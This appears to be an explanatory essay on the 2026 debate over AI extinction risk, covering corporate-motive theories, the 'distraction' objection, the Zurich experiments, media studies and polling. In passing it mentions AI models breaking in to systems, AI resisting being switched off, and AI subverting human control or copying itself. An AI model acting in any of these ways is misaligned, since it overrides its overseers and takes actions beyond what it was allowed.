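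Brockman's money complicates the idea that AI companies are using fear to get themselves regulated. OpenAI's chief executive signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, but Brockman, its president, helps pay for a campaign against many of the rules proposed in response.

After Coxon's resignation, accelerationists accused safety groups of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups had done much to spread the attacks. He concedes that safety groups are also well funded, and that some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry.

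Johnston runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, so he isn't neutral either. A weakness of his method is that he searched for accounts pushing the attacks, many of which would have posted about the biggest AI story of the year without any coordination. The study is decent evidence that industry money is behind some of the backlash, but it doesn't show how much of the backlash would disappear without that money.

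### Alexander's three rebuttals

In "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot" (October 2026), Alexander calls the theories about corporate motives "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. He also mentions people who gave up money to speak freely, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google for a decade before he resigned, but together these cases are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. They are much weaker evidence against Andreessen, whose theory already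 includes many sincere outsiders, the "Baptists".

Alexander next argues that the company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they would cooperate, which is close to what he proposes now. Altman said in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Amodei is unlikely to have made up a fear in 2013 to sell a chatbot ten years later. But, as Karpf complains, someone can hold a belief honestly and still prefer the version of it that suits his company.

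Finally, Alexander says that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Telling customers that your product might kill them does seem a risky way to sell it. Such warnings have also worked badly as a way to get protective rules, since three years of them have not produced a federal licence for AI.

A reputation for caution does help Anthropic, and Amodei says so openly. He says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He has noticed a similar effect among customers. This may well make the industry safer, but it also means Anthropic benefits when people see it as the company that takes the danger seriously. Alexander is right that there is no plot, but "clearly false" is too strong for the milder charge that Anthropic's caution also works as advertising.

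One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic concerns a letter, which the company later walked back, in which it told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. A company that wanted to advertise how frightening its models were would have told Congress the opposite.

### What a motive can show

Many skeptics have their own commercial interests in AI. Huang sells AI chips, Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and Ng runs a fund that builds them. Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he profits from AI should dismiss these skeptics' reassurances for the same reason. Other skeptics, such as David Thorstad and Arvind Narayanan, are academics with much less money at stake.

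A small calculation illustrates how much a motive should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that an honest head of an AI company would warn about a dangerous technology 90% of the time and about a harmless one 10% of the time. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate to 50%. If the company head profits from warnings and would warn about a harmless technology 60% of the time instead, a warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%. If the company head would give the warning whether or not the technology was dangerous, the estimate should stay at 10%.

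So a motive to exaggerate can justify disregarding someone's testimony, but it gives the listener no reason to go below their starting estimate of 10%. Many people who call the warnings a sales pitch go further and conclude that AI is safe. Alternating current really was dangerous, even though Edison's company had a motive to exaggerate the dangers.

Unlike testimony, an argument is something a listener can check without trusting the speaker. This is true of both Andreessen's argument that delaying AI leads to deaths and the argument that AI would resist being switched off.

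Motive matters most when outsiders can't check a company's claims. Anthropic knows things about its unreleased models that nobody else does, so others have to decide how far to believe its reports. An auditor with full access would help, especially one that the company neither chose nor paid. SB 1047 would have made auditors only partly independent. Developers would have hired them, but the state would have set the audit rules and could have fined auditors who broke them.

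## Public opinion and the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics object to warnings about extinction whether or not the company heads who give them are sincere. They argue that the public, journalists and lawmakers can attend to only so many problems, so talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job losses. The editors of *Nature* took this view in June 2023, a month after the *Statement on AI Risk*, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers their editorial.

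That paper replies that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. So the objection depends more on the probability of extinction than it first seems to. If Andrew Ng's figure of one in 10 million is right, a lawmaker who spends an afternoon on extinction has wasted it, but if the chance is 5%, it is hard to call that afternoon a distraction.

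### Regulators and the people they overlook

The critics worry about regulators at least as much as about the public. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cite a meeting with President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, where company executives made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. On this view, a company can look responsible by promising to prevent an event that may never come, without facing questions about products it already has, such as hiring software.

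The people who lose out are often poor and far from the debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that extinction is mainly a concern of wealthy parties in the global North, and points to the damage misinformation had done in Kenya before chatbots existed. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords considers fears for human existence exaggerated and does not want them to distract policymakers.

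*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps and questions most of them. One step is that talk of extinction brings hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then made people more afraid. This is probably right about 2023, though Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding earlier. Another step is that hype makes people neglect present harms, but the paper argues that companies worry a great deal about present harms because these damage their brands.

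### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more sweeping criticism in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to why so many people in AI want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace that goal to these movements, and the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the people who promise utopia and the people who warn of extinction share an ideology in which a superior intelligence decides humanity's future.

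Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, might lead people to neglect present harms. Suppose the future could hold 10 million billion people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion would then save a million lives on average, so it would count for as much as rescuing a million people today. Someone who reasons this way will nearly always rank extinction above discrimination, however small the risk, so the neglect of present harms would follow from the ideology itself.

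This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and enormous futures. But a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would be one of the worst dangers in the world even to someone who cared only about people alive now. The links with eugenics and ancient fears of the apocalypse also aren't evidence about whether an AI would resist being switched off.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises. Engineers can test whether an ordinary product is safe because it has a definite use. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can say what a complete test would be. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky would reject most of their paper, but he also opposes building AGI.

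### Rules that serve both concerns

A common reply to the distraction objection is that AI's present harms and the risk of extinction call for many of the same rules. An essay in TIME proposes independent audits, safety standards and human oversight of critical decisions. According to the essay, auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could also catch an AI that subverts human control or copies itself.

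Present harms could also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may worsen other threats to humanity. For example, if disinformation left governments unable to cooperate, they would be worse at handling a pandemic or a dangerous AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, though skeptical of existential risk from AI, similarly argues that work on present problems would help with long-term ones. It considers a flawed, fairly stupid AI connected to nuclear weapons more likely to kill millions than a superintelligence.

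The overlap is only partial. California's SB 1047 would have required audits of safeguards against mass casualties and comparable disasters, so a company could have passed while selling software that rejected job applicants because of their race. A law against biased hiring software would also do nothing about an AI that escapes its developer's control. The same auditors could check for both problems, but only if lawmakers asked them to.

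### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

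They assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about extinction differed from those of people who had read nothing:

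| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

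"Not significant" here means that the result could easily be due to chance, given the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to be supported even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines raised people's fear of extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harm, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes AI in general seem more dangerous. If talk of extinction were a distraction, people should have become less worried about immediate harm.

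Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction hypothesis. In the third experiment, which was partly an attempt to repeat such findings, the rating rose slightly. The margin of error for that result runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. The two results average to a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is small and could be chance.

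This is strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a person with one free evening or one vote has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

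### Newspapers, funders and lawmakers

Hanna and Bender could accept all of this, because their complaint is about institutions rather than individuals. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but the question is still open for political agendas, funding and regulators.

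In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to identify the harms each article described. Existential risks appeared in about 7% of articles and societal risks in about 51%. Existential risk ranked fifth of six risk categories, ahead of only environmental risk. In a second study, of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they found that left-leaning American outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and other people who misuse AI.

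These figures make it hard to claim that extinction had crowded everything else out of the news. But the researchers could not collect most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, and lawmakers may well read the paywalled newspapers. The data also end almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation. Even a 7% share could have displaced other stories. A better test would count stories about facial recognition or benefit fraud in the weeks before and after a sudden burst of news about extinction. If those stories became rarer while stories about football did not, the critics would have a good case.

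There appears to be no comparable study of lawmakers or funders, although a trade-off is more likely there because a legislature can debate only so many bills and a foundation has a fixed budget each year. But funding research on superintelligence might not take money from work on AI's present harms. A donor in the effective altruism movement who pays for that research might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets.

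### What Americans thought in late 2026

If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, the effect should have been visible in autumn 2026, because Coxon's posts had just brought the subject to an enormous audience. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

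Other worries were also growing. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that in an October Pew Research Center survey, the share who expected AI to harm the environment and school education had risen sharply, mainly because of young adults. The public does not seem to have forgotten about present harms, though worry about them might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

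Most Americans also want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. So most people evidently see no need to choose between addressing a present harm and a future one.

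In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% of respondents wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Donald Trump's promise not to hinder the industry in any way therefore conflicts with what most voters, including many of his own, want.

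### Concern, belief and priority

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 73% that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity. Being concerned about something, thinking it likely and treating it as a priority are different, and the numbers fall steeply from one to the next:

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
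| Very concerned about it | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of the country's top two issues for them | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

The last two figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list of top issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. The poll came before the September news, so the share who put AI first may have risen since.

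Someone such as Joseph Carlsmith can think extinction unlikely and still be very concerned about it because it would be so terrible. People who think extinction is likely but don't care much are harder to explain. Some may expect it to happen long after they are dead. Others probably gave a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

An earlier YouGov poll supports the second explanation. In it, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Answers like these show which dangers come to mind, but they are close to useless as estimates of probability.

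Max Roser of Our World in Data reads the 73% as the share who "believe there is a risk", which is reasonable if the risk can be small. Headlines often go further. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently covered the same poll. The second headline uses the word "fear", but a person who sees a moderate risk may not be afraid.

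### How the wording changes the answer

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. The 27-point difference between this and Quinnipiac's 73% three and a half years later is not a reliable measure of how much fear grew, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with.

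YouGov's own figures suggest a smaller and more political change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction comes to be seen as a liberal cause, as climate change was, people may start to answer by party, which would make polls an even worse measure of what they think of the danger.

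Survey results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% chose that answer, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or harm in daily life, and 34% of Americans expected more good. A skeptic could accurately cite the 34%, and a doomer the 9%. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

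Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys online, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. People also sign up for YouGov's panel, which may explain some of the belief in deadly aliens. The Zurich experiments also used volunteers recruited online, but this matters less because Hoes and Gilardi were comparing groups within the sample, not estimating what the whole country thinks.

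### Other countries, and the experts

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tended to be more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar finding from Gallup. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of what AI will do, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

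The pattern also appeared in the United States in the earlier YouGov poll. Among people who never used AI tools, 37% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them often. This counts against the view that the fear comes from films and would fade with experience. However, frequent users may also read more news about AI, so their concern may not come from using it.

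AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI in general. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 51% of the public but only 15% of AI experts said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, though the question did not cover catastrophe.

The nearest comparison on extinction itself is a YouGov survey about technology in general, in which 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Among those who had worked in the technology industry, the figure was 43%, so they were no less worried, though they were not necessarily experts on AI. In the same survey, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.
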